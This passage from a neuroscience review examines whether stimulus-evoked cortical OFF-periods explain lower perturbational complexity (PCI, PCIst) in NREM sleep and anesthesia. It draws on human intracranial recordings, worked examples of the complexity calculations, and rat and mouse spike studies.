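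Pigorini and colleagues did not record spikes, so they could not observe the silence directly. They relied on earlier studies in animals and humans showing that a drop in the power of fast activity reliably marks the down-states of spontaneous slow waves. Evoked waves resemble spontaneous ones, so it is reasonable to use the same marker for both. However, the drop cannot show whether nearly all the neurons stopped firing or many of them only slowed down. Spike recordings in animals help to distinguish between these possibilities.

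Two observations suggest that the pulses caused the OFF-periods rather than coinciding with ones that would have happened anyway. First, cortical neurons can spend most of deep sleep in up-states, with only occasional down-states. Second, the pulses triggered suppression even when the activity just before them was low in amplitude and looked like wakefulness.

### Measuring whether activity still depends on the pulse

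Pigorini and colleagues used the phase-locking factor (PLF) to find out how long the pulse affected the cortex. Cattani and colleagues later used it in their simulation. The phase of a wave is its position in its cycle, such as a peak or a trough.

One can picture the phase on each trial as an arrow of length 1, pointing in a direction between 0 and 360 degrees. The PLF is the length of the average arrow:

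PLF(t) = | (1/N) · Σ exp(i·φₖ(t)) |

Here N is the number of trials, and φₖ(t) is the phase on trial k at time t. The PLF is 1 if all the arrows point the same way and close to 0 if they point in random directions, because random arrows mostly cancel. With only 30 trials, the average of random arrows still has a typical length of about 0.16, and it exceeds 0.32 about one time in 20. Pigorini and colleagues set their threshold from the values before the pulse and counted only PLFs that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

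In wakefulness, phase locking between 8 and 100 Hz remained significant until about 500 ms after the pulse. In N3, it ended at about 200 ms and did not return during the third part of the wave.

As in the simulation, fast activity returned to roughly its waking strength after the OFF-period, but its timing no longer followed the pulse. The recovery of power makes this loss of phase locking informative. There is little fast activity during an OFF-period, so its phase is mostly noise and a low PLF is expected. If power had stayed low, the result would show only that the cortex had gone quiet.

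Variable restart times would produce exactly this pattern. If the timing of a wave varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of σ seconds, and the variation follows a bell curve, then the expected PLF at a frequency of f Hz is:

PLF = exp(−½·(2π·f·σ)²)

At 10 Hz, a standard deviation of 24 ms in restart times lowers the PLF to 0.32. At 2 Hz, the same drop would require about 120 ms. Moderate variation in restart times can therefore disrupt phase locking in fast activity while leaving the slow wave well aligned.

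This limits the claim that the sleeping cortex loses the trace of the pulse. The third part of the slow wave appears in the average of the 30 trials, so it must still occur at a fairly consistent time. Pigorini and colleagues removed frequencies below 8 Hz before calculating the PLF, partly because slow waves blur its timing. Their result therefore concerns the faster activity, which also distinguishes a waking response from a single slow wave. With 30 trials, they could also have missed weak phase locking after 200 ms.

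### Do the suppression and the loss of locking go together?

If OFF-periods cut the response short, its duration should vary with them across recording contacts. Pigorini and colleagues tested this in the half of each patient's contacts with the strongest slow waves. Among these, contacts with larger slow waves had deeper high-frequency suppression, and contacts where suppression peaked earlier lost phase locking earlier. Both correlations were significant in all eight patients, and *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* reports the same two correlations in rats under propofol.

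The first correlation fits the idea that a stronger response activates more of the potassium current that silences neurons. But the slow wave and the suppression may be two measurements of one event, in which case they would be correlated whatever caused it.

The second correlation bears more directly on the hypothesis because it connects the silence to the loss of the pulse's influence, but it does not show that one causes the other. For example, a contact far from the stimulated site may receive the signal later, which would delay both the silence and the loss of phase locking. A causal test would have to prevent the OFF-period and see whether phase locking lasts longer.

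### Contacts that fell silent but stayed locked

At a few contacts next to the stimulated site, the pulse evoked a large slow wave and high-frequency suppression even in wakefulness, much as it did in sleep. Yet phase locking at these contacts still lasted about 500 ms. A local OFF-period, or at least something with the same electrical signature, was evidently not enough to cut phase locking short.

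Spike recordings from awake patients make it less likely that the waking suppression was an electrical artifact rather than a real drop in firing. In *Intracortical mechanisms of single pulse electrical stimulation (SPES) evoked excitations and inhibitions*, Hajnal, Szabó and colleagues (2024) inserted fine electrodes through the layers of the frontal cortex in seven people with epilepsy and stimulated the cortical surface with 10 mA pulses. In one patient, they could separate the spikes of 26 neurons. Firing rose in the first 50 ms, fell below its usual rate from 55 to 200 ms, and then rose again. In the four patients whose cortical layers they could identify, the pattern of currents across the layers during the fall closely resembled that of a sleep down-state.

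These neurons were 2.5 cm from the stimulated electrodes, so a strong pulse can reduce firing in awake cortex that far away. However, the spikes were recorded in one patient, and all the fine electrodes were in or very near the area where seizures began.

Pigorini and colleagues suggest that signals from the rest of the network kept the nearby contacts locked to the pulse. In wakefulness, distant areas respond to the pulse without falling silent, and their activity stays locked to it. They send signals back to the silenced area, which resumes firing under their influence. In sleep, the distant areas also have OFF-periods, so they send back no well-timed signal.

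The one-switch model from the previous section shows how this could work. In the wake-like network, with b = 0.3, a very strong pulse that adds 0.9 to adaptation raises it to 1.2 and silences the network. Without input from other areas, the network restarts at 208 or 318 ms, depending on which of the two slightly different inputs used earlier it receives. If other areas send a brief extra input of 0.3 exactly 150 ms after the pulse, adaptation has by then fallen to about 0.27, low enough for the extra input to restart the network in both cases. The network then resumes at 150 ms on every trial, and its activity remains locked to the pulse.

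Pigorini and colleagues also cite the frequencies involved as evidence of feedback. Phase locking above 30 Hz lasted only about 70 ms in both wakefulness and sleep, and the long-lasting waking response was between 8 and 30 Hz. In the visual cortex of monkeys, signals traveling forward from one area to the next are mainly above 30 Hz, while feedback arrives in the alpha band, around 10 Hz. But fast rhythms also lose phase locking more easily because the same timing variation is a larger fraction of their cycle. At 40 Hz, a variation of 6 ms lowers the expected PLF to 0.32. The frequencies are compatible with feedback but do not rule out other explanations, and Pigorini and colleagues did not interrupt the feedback to see whether phase locking ended.

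A later comparison of electrical and magnetic pulses shows why the nearby contacts behaved so differently from the rest. *Transcranial magnetic vs intracranial electric stimulation* (Comolatti, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) recorded scalp responses to magnetic pulses in 22 healthy people and to electrical pulses in 31 patients with epilepsy. It repeated the test in N3 with 12 of the healthy people and 13 of the patients. The paper estimated that the electric field peaked at about 1,560 volts per meter for the electrical pulse and 120 for the magnetic one, though the electrical pulse's field was confined to a much smaller volume.

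The researchers also calculated PCIst, a faster variant of PCI with a different scale:

| Pulse and state | Scalp channels with high-frequency suppression | Mean PCIst |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic, awake | About 5% | 59 |
| Magnetic, N3 | More than a third | 21 |
| Electrical, awake | About 25% | 38 |
| Electrical, N3 | More than a third | 20 |

The magnetic results show that sleep makes the cortex prone to suppression in healthy people, so epilepsy cannot fully explain what Pigorini and colleagues saw. The electrical results show that a strong enough pulse can also suppress activity in awake cortex. Comolatti and colleagues propose that both effects depend on adaptation and inhibition. Sleep strengthens these processes, so neurons fall silent after even a weak pulse, while an intense pulse activates them enough to silence cortex that would otherwise keep firing.

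Averaged over the scalp, suppression was about the same after an electrical pulse in wakefulness as after a magnetic pulse in sleep, but mean PCIst was 38 for the electrical pulses and 21 for the magnetic ones. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups also differed in health and medication, but it agrees with the results from nearby contacts in the earlier study. The amount of suppression does not determine the complexity of the response. It probably matters whether enough of the network stays active to sustain the response.

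### Signals that still travel in sleep

Another group measured activity at higher frequencies, which follow the firing of local neurons more closely. *Sleep modulates cortical connectivity and excitability in humans* (2015) reports responses to single electrical pulses in 11 patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain. The researchers used the evoked waves to measure connectivity and activity between 100 and 200 Hz to measure neuronal firing, both near the stimulated site and farther away. Immediately after the pulse, the fast activity decreased at sites strongly connected to the stimulated one, more so during sleep. This agrees with the suppression Pigorini and colleagues found in different patients and a different frequency range.

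In *The neural tides of sleep and consciousness*, Usami, Korzeniewska and colleagues reanalyzed the group's data to measure how well fast activity at one site predicted later activity at another. The result was less expected. After pulses to the frontal lobe, activity there was a better predictor of activity in the parietal lobe, farther back, during slow-wave sleep than during wakefulness. The difference appeared 245 to 280 ms after the pulse, by which time phase locking had ended in the other study.

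The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Usami and colleagues excluded sites where the pulse suppressed fast activity, because suppression would have interfered with their method. They therefore measured the spread of activity only among sites without obvious OFF-periods. Their method also detects one area's influence on another even when the activity doesn't keep a fixed phase relative to the pulse. One area may still affect the next after activity in both has lost that fixed phase. But the result does rule out a version of the hypothesis in which areas stop communicating altogether in deep sleep.

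### Sleepers with and without an experience

Pigorini and colleagues suggest that a shorter response matters for consciousness because conscious perception seems to need cortical activity that stays stable for hundreds of milliseconds. They also relate their result to effective information, a measure of how precisely causes determine effects, but they did not calculate it. The clinical protocol did not let them wake the patients to ask what they had experienced. They chose N3 early in the night because people woken from it often report no experience.

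Comparing sleep with wakefulness also leaves many other differences uncontrolled, including brain chemistry, muscle tone and attention to the surroundings. To reduce this problem, Nieminen, Gosseries and colleagues (2016), in *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness*, compared responses within NREM sleep according to whether the sleeper reported an experience on waking.

Researchers applied magnetic pulses to the upper parietal cortex, near the midline, while volunteers were in sleep stage N2 or the stage after it, N3. They then woke the volunteers with an alarm and asked what had been going through their minds. Eleven people took part, and six provided usable data over 29 nights. After the researchers removed unsure answers and poor recordings, 187 awakenings remained. Volunteers described an experience in 70 of these, were sure they had had one but could not recall its content in 39,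 and were sure they had had none in 78.

The researchers combined the first two groups and analyzed the pulses from the last 30 seconds before each awakening. When sleepers reported no experience, the pulse evoked a larger negative deflection at about 200 ms, when the depth electrodes had shown suppression. Phase locking in the alpha band (8–13 Hz) was also shorter, with a median of 159 ms, compared with 190 ms before reports of an experience and 226 ms in wakefulness. The difference between the two sleep conditions was significant in the alpha band (P = 0.028, one-tailed) but not at higher frequencies.

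These results are in the direction the bistability account predicts. Sleep stage does not seem to explain them, since separate analyses of N2 and N3 gave similar results, but sleep depth can vary within a stage. The response to a magnetic pulse depends partly on the size of the slow wave already under way, so stronger background slow waves could have enlarged the evoked response and also made experiences less likely. This would be compatible with bistability, but the response to the pulse would then add little information to the background EEG.

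The study also gives less direct evidence of neuronal silence than the work with depth electrodes, because Nieminen and colleagues did not measure high-frequency suppression. They treated a larger deflection as a sign of stronger bistability because the intracranial recordings had connected the two.

Among awakenings with a described experience, longer reports tended to follow smaller deflections, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.21, P = 0.039, one-tailed) and accounted for only about 4% of the variation in report length. As a control, the researchers repeated the analyses with pulses from two to two and a half minutes before each awakening. The differences between the two kinds of report disappeared, as expected if the reports reflected the last moments of sleep. The correlation was also no longer significant, but it fell only to 0.15, so the control provides little evidence about whether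 report length depends on those last moments in particular.

In one of the six volunteers, the responses at first differed from those of the others. The researchers suspected that the pulses were too weak, so they raised the field from 100 to 125 volts per meter and analyzed only the later nights. The adjustment was reasonable, because a weak pulse may well fail to trigger a slow wave. But excluding data that depart from the general pattern also makes a positive result more likely, and in a group of six, one volunteer can strongly affect the findings.

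Nieminen and colleagues could not calculate PCI for these awakenings because each provided at most 14 usable pulses. The study therefore does not show whether PCI itself is lower when a sleeper has no experience to report.

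## How a silent period lowers the computed score

Nieminen and colleagues could not calculate PCI from 14 pulses because the calculation starts with an average over many trials. Averaging removes activity whose timing varies from trial to trial, even when that activity is strong. If an OFF-period ends at unpredictable times, this first step therefore removes the activity that follows it, which affects the score.

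### What averaging removes

Ongoing brain activity is unrelated to the pulse, so at any moment after the pulse it is positive on some trials and negative on others. Averaging N trials shrinks this background in proportion to 1/√N, so about a twelfth of it remains after 150 trials. A response that occurs at exactly the same time on every trial keeps its full size.

Most activity after the pulse lies somewhere between these extremes. The previous section's formula for the expected phase-locking factor also gives the fraction of a rhythm's amplitude that survives averaging when its timing scatters from trial to trial. The table gives the scatter as a standard deviation:

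| Frequency | Amplitude left with 5 ms of scatter | Amplitude left with 30 ms of scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Hz | 99.8% | 93% |
| 10 Hz | 95% | 17% |
| 20 Hz | 82% | Less than 0.1% |

After an OFF-period that ends at different times in different trials, the average across trials can contain a large slow wave and almost no fast activity, even though every trial contains both.

### From voltages to ones and zeros

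Each scalp electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many parts of the cortex. To separate them, Casali and colleagues estimated the currents at more than a thousand places on the cortical surface that would produce the averaged voltages at 60 electrodes. Many arrangements of currents fit the same voltages, so they used a method that favors small currents overall. The resulting estimates are spatially blurred, so neighboring places tend to have similar values.

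The next step is to decide which currents are too large to be leftover background. Gaglioti, Cardinale and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics*, applied Casali's procedure to a simulated brain and described it in detail:

1. Rescale the activity at each place by its mean and standard deviation before the pulse.
2. Draw values at random from the period before the pulse and average them across trials, as if they were a response.
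3. At each moment, note the largest absolute value at any place.
4. Repeat this 500 times and set the threshold at the level that these largest values exceed only 5% of the time.

Taking the largest value across all places makes the threshold strict. This is needed because, with a thousand places, a few would exceed an ordinary threshold by chance at almost every moment.

Late activity can disappear at this point if its timing varies between trials. Suppose the cortex produces a 10 Hz rhythm on every trial, with peaks as large as one standard deviation of the background. Averaging 150 trials reduces the background's standard deviation to 0.08 of its original value. With 5 ms of scatter in the rhythm's timing, the averaged rhythm peaks at nearly 12 of these smaller standard deviations. With 30 ms, it peaks at about two. The threshold for a thousand independent places would be around four,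 so the rhythm would appear in the grid with 5 ms of scatter but not with 30 ms.

Whether the weakened rhythm reaches the threshold depends on its size and the number of pulses. With 600 pulses instead of 150, it would peak at about four standard deviations and might just reach the threshold. A gap in the grid therefore means only that the experiment detected no consistent response there, and the pulse may still have had an effect.

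A current becomes a one if its absolute value is above the threshold and a zero otherwise, so a strong current in either direction counts as a one. A one means that the current differs from its level before the pulse, but not necessarily that neurons are firing. During a large evoked slow wave, many neurons may be silent while the grid is full of ones.

### Counting distinct patterns

Compression relies on repetition. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976, reads a string of ones and zeros from left to right and cuts it into pieces. It extends each piece one entry at a time until the piece no longer matches anything that began earlier in the string, then starts the next one. The earlier match may overlap the current piece, so a long run of zeros needs only one piece. Whatever remains at the end also counts as a piece.

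The two grids below each show activity at four places over eight moments. In both, every place is active for the first two moments. For the remaining six, the first grid is empty, while in the second each place has its own pattern of activity.

| Place | Short identical burst | Varied later activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 |
| 2 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 0 |
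| 3 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 |

To turn a grid into a string, read down the four places at the first moment, then at the second, and so on. The first grid gives eight ones followed by 24 zeros, which the algorithm cuts into three pieces:

1 | 11111110 | 00000000000000000000000

The second grid needs seven:

1 | 11111110 | 01 | 0100 | 0001 | 001011 | 1000001

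The third piece is 01 because 0 had already occurred but 01 had not. The last piece repeats an earlier stretch and runs to the end of the string.

The number of pieces also depends on the size of the grid and on how many ones it contains, so PCI corrects for both:

PCI = c · log₂L / (L · H)

H = −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

Here c is the number of pieces, L is the number of entries in the grid and p is the proportion of ones. H is the source entropy, which is 1 when half the entries are ones and falls towards 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. A long random string with the same proportion of ones is expected to have about L·H/log₂L pieces. PCI is c divided by this expected number.

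For both small grids, L is 32 and log₂L is 5. A quarter of the entries in the first are ones, so H is 0.81 and the score is 3 × 5 / (32 × 0.81), or 0.58. Half the entries in the second are ones, so H is 1 and the score is 7 × 5 / 32, or 1.09. The second score exceeds 1 because the correction is accurate only for long strings. The contrast between the scores also grows with grid size. If 1,000 places all showed the same short burst, the string would still split into only three pieces, and the score would fall to 0.006.

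Because the formula divides by the entropy, it could give a score near 1 when the pulse evokes almost no response. The few ones in the grid are then mostly false positives scattered at random, so the grid is about as hard to compress as a random grid with the same share of ones. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* accepts only grids with an entropy above 0.08 to prevent this. A grid has that entropy when about 1% of its entries are ones, which is the false-positive rate of the paper's statistics.

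### PCIst: counting changes in the averaged waves

Comolatti, Pigorini and colleagues (2019) developed PCIst in *A fast and general method to empirically estimate the complexity* partly because PCI is slow and needs estimates of cortical sources. They also wanted to avoid a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 3 and a signal swings quickly between 5 and 7 on top of a slow wave, the grid shows an unbroken row of ones, and the fast swings don't appear in it.

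PCIst breaks the averaged electrode signals into principal components, a small set of waveforms that add up, in different proportions, to the signal at every electrode. One component is enough if all the electrodes record the same wave at different sizes, but it takes at least two if the wave reaches some electrodes later than others. The researchers keep the components that together account for 99% of the response's strength and discard those that hardly stand out from the activity before the pulse.

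The score depends on the cutoff for discarding components. The default in the published code, renzocom's *PCIst*, is a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.1. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* raised it to 1.8 for its rat experiments because this was the lowest value at which stretches of recording with no response had a median score of zero.

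The researchers next measure how often each remaining component changes. They take one moment as a reference and mark every other moment as similar if its voltage lies within a distance ε of the reference, and different if it doesn't. Each switch between similar and different from one moment to the next is a state transition. They repeat this with every moment as the reference, and do the same for the period before the pulse.

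If ε is 2, a component with the values 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, 4 after the pulse switches five times, whichever moment serves as the reference. A component with a single broad wave, such as 0, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, switches only twice. If the signal before the pulse stays close to zero, it has no transitions at this ε, so the two components contribute 5 and 2 to the score.

In general, the contribution of component n is:

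ΔNSTₙ = T · [NST(response) − k · NST(baseline)]

NST is the average number of state transitions per moment, and T is the number of moments in the response. The calculation uses whichever of many values of ε gives the largest difference, so it adapts to the size of each component. The default k is 1.2, so a component adds to the score only if it changes state at least 20% more often after the pulse than before it.

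PCIst is the sum of these contributions, or equivalently:

PCIst = number of components × average ΔNST

PCIst multiplies the number of components by the number of transitions per component, so three components with five transitions each give a score of 15, and a single component with two gives a score of 2. Halving both factors lowers the score by three quarters. PCIst can exceed 1, and it tends to be higher when the analysis covers a longer period. The default period is 300 ms for magnetic pulses and about 600 ms for electrical pulses inside the skull, so scores from the two kinds of experiment are hard to compare directly.

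Comolatti and colleagues tested PCIst on 382 recordings from 108 healthy people. The mean score was 47.9 in wakefulness and 14.2 in NREM sleep or under anesthesia, and scores correlated with PCI (r = 0.82). PCIst took less than a second to compute, compared with about four and a half minutes for PCI. Among 43 UWS patients, PCIst was high in all nine with a high PCI, but also in four of the 34 with a low PCI.

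They also calculated PCIst for nine patients with electrodes inside the skull, eight of whom had taken part in the study by Pigorini and colleagues. PCIst was lower in NREM sleep than in wakefulness at all 42 stimulated sites, by 47% on average. The electrodes' pulses make no click and do not touch the scalp, so the drop cannot come from a change in how the brain processes the sound or feel of a magnetic coil.

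### Three routes to a low score

A response can score low because it ends early, because it stays local, or because it is the same everywhere. PCI does not penalize these equally. Consider an idealized grid of 1,000 places and 100 moments, in which each active place switches on and off at random and is on half the time. The formula gives approximately these scores:

| Response | PCI |
|---|---|
| All places active throughout, each with its own sequence | 1 |
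| The same, but all activity ends after 30 moments | 0.55 |
| The same, but only 50 places respond | 0.4 |
| All places active throughout, with one shared sequence | Less than 0.01 |

Cutting the response to 30% of its length lowers the score only to 0.55, because the score is divided by entropy and the emptier grid also has lower entropy. This correction also offsets part of the drop when few places respond. When all places share one sequence, half the entries are still ones, so the correction doesn't raise the score, which is close to zero.

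Real responses fall within a much narrower range. The sleeping volunteer's local response and widespread slow wave had almost the same score, a little under half the waking one. Even a stereotyped slow wave starts and stops at slightly different times in different places, which adds patterns to the grid. The waking response is far from random, since nearby places tend to be active together.

An OFF-period can contribute to a low score in three ways. The response seems to end early if firing resumes at variable times. It may also stay local after a weak pulse or look similar everywhere after a strong one, as in the sleep experiments.

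In PCIst, a response that ends early has fewer state transitions, and one that is the same everywhere has fewer components. A local response usually has few components too, because most electrodes record little beyond background. Looking at transitions and components separately can therefore help show how a response has become simpler, which a single PCI score cannot show.

### Following the score over time

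PCI(t) is the score accumulated by time t after the pulse, calculated from the number of pieces found so far instead of the final number. It rises when the response adds a new pattern and stays level when the response has ended or only repeats itself.

In the small grid with the short burst, the last cut between pieces falls at the third moment, and only zeros follow. In the small grid with varied activity, the algorithm completes new pieces at the third, fourth, fifth, seventh and eighth moments, so the count keeps rising to the end.

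In *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues (2018) defined the end of the score's growth as the moment when PCI(t), rounded to two decimal places, first reached its maximum. The rounding keeps a tiny late increase from shifting the result. They compared this time with the timing of OFF-periods in patients.

In the recordings of Casali and colleagues, the waking and unconscious curves separated fastest between 50 and 150 ms after the pulse. That is rather early for an OFF-period to explain all of the separation. Rosanova and colleagues found that high-frequency suppression in eight healthy sleepers began at about 127 ms on average, when much of the separation should already have happened.

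Part of the gap may be technical. To measure power at 20 Hz, Rosanova and colleagues had to analyze several cycles of 50 ms each, so the strong burst just after the pulse could have hidden the start of the suppression. The two studies also recorded from partly different people, and Casali's unconscious group included people under anesthesia. But the response may also become simpler before the neurons fall silent, for example because the first wave in sleep is already larger, slower and more uniform. PCI(t) alone is not enough to tell these possibilities apart.

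### What the calculation cannot show

Neither index can show whether any neuron fell silent. Late zeros in the grid could mean that the neurons stopped firing and stayed silent, that they paused and resumed at variable times, or that they never paused but their activity gradually drifted out of step with the pulse. A response too weak to reach the threshold would also produce zeros.

PCI also doesn't depend on where the activity occurs. Before compressing the grid, researchers sort the places by their total activity, so neighboring rows may come from opposite ends of the brain. The same time courses would give the same score whether they followed the brain's fiber tracts or appeared at random places. Destexhe and colleagues suggest that future measures should account for spatial arrangement, since complexity may differ between levels of the cortical hierarchy.

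Rosanova and colleagues therefore needed a separate analysis of the same recordings to look for OFF-periods. They calculated the power of activity above 20 Hz on each trial before averaging across trials. Power is never negative, so activity at different times on different trials does not cancel. For the 10 Hz rhythm with 30 ms of scatter, averaging the waves first leaves only about 3% of a typical trial's power, while averaging the single-trial powers keeps all of it.

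Using the two analyses together can separate cases that PCI alone cannot distinguish. If power drops and then recovers while the late part of the grid stays empty, cortical activity has resumed but is not consistently related to the pulse. If power never drops, an OFF-period is an unlikely explanation for the low score.

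## Firing and silence in animal sleep and under anesthesia

Animal experiments can show whether high-frequency suppression reflects neuronal silence. In rats and mice, researchers can place electrodes next to neurons and count spikes before and after each pulse. They can also give one animal several anesthetics on different days. Such experiments confirm that pulses silence cortical neurons in sleep, but also show that pulses can silence neurons in waking animals, whose responses remain complex.

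### Three anesthetics in rats

In *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* (2021), Arena, Comolatti and colleagues recorded EEG from 12 rats through a grid of small screws covering most of the cortex in both hemispheres. A wire electrode delivered a 50-microampere pulse to the secondary motor cortex, a well-connected frontal area, every 10 seconds. The researchers tested each rat awake, with its head held still, and then under propofol, sevoflurane or ketamine. They raised the dose until the rat no longer reacted to a tail pinch, so all three drugs had the same effect on behavior.

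Their effects on the response were not the same. In each cell of the table, the first value is from wakefulness and the second from anesthesia:

| Measure | Propofol (9 rats) | Sevoflurane (10 rats) | Ketamine (8 rats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIst | 42.35 → 6.63 | 32.50 → 8.57 | 41.80 → 21.14 |
| Principal components | 4.44 → 1.55 | 3.80 → 1.80 | 4.37 → 3.62 |
| State transitions per component | 9.42 → 4.14 | 8.33 → 4.38 | 9.36 → 5.50 |
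| Power at 20–40 Hz, 80–180 ms after the pulse (dB) | +4.13 → −0.79 | +4.01 → −1.04 | +4.25 → −1.47 |
| End of phase locking (ms) | 320 → 130 | 270 → 120 | 320 → 230 |
| Electrodes with a later rise in fast power | 100% → 33% | 100% → 45% | 100% → 90% |

Under propofol, the number of components fell by 65% and the transitions per component by 56%. PCIst is the product of the two, so it fell by 84%. The response became more uniform across the cortex and varied much less over time. Sevoflurane had nearly the same effect.

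These scores leave out the first 80 ms after the pulse, when the response was about equally complex with and without propofol. In waking rats, complexity then dipped and rose again to a peak at about 210 ms, but under propofol this second rise was missing. The two curves separated at about 80 ms, when high-frequency suppression also began. This timing fits the bistability account better than the human data do, because in humans complexity seemed to diverge before the suppression started. However, Arena and colleagues calculated the curves in 100 ms windows, so the match is only approximate.

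To check whether propofol had simply weakened the cortex's reaction to the pulse, the researchers varied the pulse from 40 to 100 microamperes in five rats. The first part of the response grew with pulse strength by similar amounts in both conditions, but PCIst was lower under propofol at every strength in all five animals. Under propofol, stronger pulses also made the suppression deeper and longer.

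Adaptation would have this effect. In the one-switch model with b = 0.8, doubling what the pulse adds to adaptation, from 0.4 to 0.8, lengthens the silence from 248 to 277 ms. In waking rats, the pulse caused only brief, shallow suppression. This suppression was weaker farther from the stimulating electrode and did not grow with stronger pulses. Arena and colleagues suspect that it has a different cause, probably inhibitory neurons that the pulse briefly activates.

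They also compared the timing of the suppression with the end of phase locking. Under propofol, phase locking ended later when the suppression ended later (R² = 0.33), but its end was unrelated to when the suppression began. On average, phase locking and the suppression both ended about 130 ms after the pulse. Variable restart times would explain this, since phase locking would end when neurons resumed firing, not when they stopped. But the correlation rests on 20 points from five rats, and the method for measuring power and phase blurs both in time, which could make the suppression and phase locking appear to end together.

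Anesthetics also do more than make the cortex bistable. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (Kordas, 2026) reviews experiments on layer 5 pyramidal cells in mice. In awake animals, depolarizing the outermost branches of these cells made the cell bodies fire strongly, but under anesthesia this effect disappeared. Those branches receive much of the feedback from other areas. If this feedback no longer drives firing, the cortex might give a simple response even without OFF-periods, so OFF-periods may not explain all of the fall in PCIst under propofol.

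### Suppression under ketamine

Under ketamine, fast power fell at least as far as under propofol and began falling at about the same time, but PCIst only halved. Neither the number of components nor the duration of phase locking dropped significantly, though with eight rats, phase locking could still have shortened considerably. If the depth of the suppression determined complexity, ketamine should have lowered PCIst about as much as propofol did.

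The two drugs differed more in the later return of fast activity, which occurred at 90% of the electrodes under ketamine but at only a third under propofol. In waking rats, this activity was still phase-locked to the pulse. Under propofol it began after phase locking had ended, and under ketamine it began sometimes before and sometimes after.

Arena and colleagues also found that the electrodes' signals were less widely coordinated during the suppression under both drugs than in wakefulness, but that this gap then widened only under propofol. They measured coordination as the share of other electrodes with which each electrode kept a consistent phase difference from trial to trial. Under propofol, this share averaged 0.39 during the suppression, compared with 0.73 in wakefulness, and afterwards it fell to 0.16, while the waking value was still 0.62. Under ketamine, it averaged 0.55 during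 the suppression, compared with 0.75 in wakefulness, and afterwards it was 0.59, no longer significantly below the waking value of 0.69.

Sarasso and colleagues had made a similar comparison in people in 2015, using xenon instead of sevoflurane. According to Kordas, volunteers made unresponsive with ketamine still had complex cortical responses and later described vivid experiences, while those made similarly unresponsive with propofol or xenon did neither. A low complexity score therefore reflects more than unresponsiveness.

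The rats showed the same contrast between drugs, but their ketamine scores were well below their waking scores. The dose may partly explain this, since Kordas notes that deeper ketamine anesthesia makes cortical activity slower and less complex. It is also unclear what the intermediate score means for a rat's experience, because rats cannot report dreams.

The EEG recordings also don't show how many neurons had stopped firing. A change of −0.79 dB means that power fell by only about 17%, and −1.47 dB means that it fell by about 29%. These are averages over the whole electrode grid, so they could reflect complete silence in a few places or slightly weaker activity in many.

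### Spikes in naturally sleeping rats

Cavelli, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Sleep/wake changes in perturbational complexity in rats and mice*, recorded the spikes directly with Neuropixels probes, thin silicon shafts that can record from 384 points at once. They inserted the probes through the layers of the cortex and into the structures below. The rats moved freely and slept naturally, and received about 100 electrical pulses in each of wakefulness, NREM sleep and REM sleep.

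For each rat, the experimenters chose the weakest pulse that could trigger a slow wave in NREM sleep. They therefore partly determined the sleeping response in advance, as Cattani and colleagues did in their simulations, but they did not choose the pulse for its effects in the other two states.

In NREM sleep, PCIst was on average 50% lower than in wakefulness and 51% lower than in REM sleep. The comparison with REM sleep is useful because rats are largely cut off from their surroundings in both sleep states. Phase locking between 8 and 40 Hz was also shorter in NREM sleep than in the other two states. In eight rats, PCIst also fell to about the NREM level under sevoflurane or dexmedetomidine, a sedative that produces slow waves.

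Almost all of the fall in PCIst came from state transitions. The number of principal components was usually two in every state, whereas Arena and colleagues had found fewer components under propofol. The difference probably arises because each probe sampled a single area of cortex. It could detect that local activity had become simpler over time, but not that distant areas had become more alike.

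The researchers then analyzed spikes in six rats that had enough identifiable neurons and reliable changes in PCIst:

| After the pulse | Wakefulness | NREM sleep | REM sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulses followed by an OFF-period of at least 30 ms | 48% | 81% | 48% |
| Mean length of the silence on single trials | 39 ms | 80 ms | 37 ms |
| Firing after an OFF-period | Rises above its earlier level | No such rebound | Rises above its earlier level |

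During NREM sleep, neurons stopped firing after the pulse, which is direct evidence that the early human studies lacked. The silences closely resembled the rats' natural OFF-periods in both the size of the accompanying slow wave and the distribution of currents across the cortical layers. Natural OFF-periods lasted about 48 ms on average in ordinary sleep and 97 ms after six hours of sleep deprivation.

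The waking results are harder to reconcile with the simple claim that silence lowers complexity. On average, 48% of pulses silenced the waking cortex for at least 30 ms, yet PCIst was still about twice as high as in NREM sleep. The standard deviation across recordings was 45 percentage points, close to the maximum possible for that average, so some recordings must have shown an OFF-period after almost every waking pulse and others after almost none.

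Short silences also occur in waking animals without any pulse. *Detection of neuronal OFF periods as low amplitude neural activity segments* reports that quiet stretches in spontaneous recordings from mouse cortex were longest and most frequent in NREM sleep, but shorter ones appeared in half of the REM periods and occasionally in wakefulness. Each came with a slow wave, which was larger when the quiet stretch was longer. OFF-periods have no standard minimum length, so the share of pulses counted as triggering one during wakefulness depends partly on the minimum researchers choose.

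Cavelli and colleagues also tested mice whose excitatory neurons fire in response to blue light. Light avoids a problem with electrical pulses, which can excite nerve fibers that only pass by the electrode. In the parietal cortex, the light pulses consistently caused OFF-periods in NREM sleep but not in wakefulness. PCIst in parietal and other posterior areas was also lower in NREM sleep than in wakefulness.

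In the prefrontal cortex, long OFF-periods followed the pulse in all three states, and PCIst did not reliably distinguish the states. This would make sense if OFF-periods lower PCIst, because they occurred in every state. Firing also rebounded strongly after these OFF-periods, so a rebound does not guarantee a complex response. The comparison included only four prefrontal recordings, and the responses were often small, so neither conclusion is secure.

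### Longer and shorter silences within one state

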